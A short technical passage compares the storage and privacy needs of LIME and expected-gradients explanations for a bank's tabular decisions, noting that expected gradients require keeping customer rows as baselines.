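For a table with 20 numeric columns and four bins per column, the record for LIME needs only 260 numbers. The bank could store these with each decision without keeping any customer's row. Expected gradients use whole rows as baselines, so the bank would have to keep and protect those rows or a representative subset.
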